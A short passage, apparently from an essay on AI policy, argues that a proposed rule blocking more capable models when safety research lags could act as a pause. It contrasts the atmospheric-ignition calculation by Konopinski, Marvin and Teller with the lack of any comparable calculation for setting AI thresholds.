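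Amodei's fifth rule could itself become a pause, since it would block more capable models whenever safety research fell behind. How strict it was would depend on the levels regulators chose. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could calculate that, at any temperature, air would lose energy faster than fusion supplied it. Regulators have no such calculation for AI, so they would have to choose the levels by judgment.
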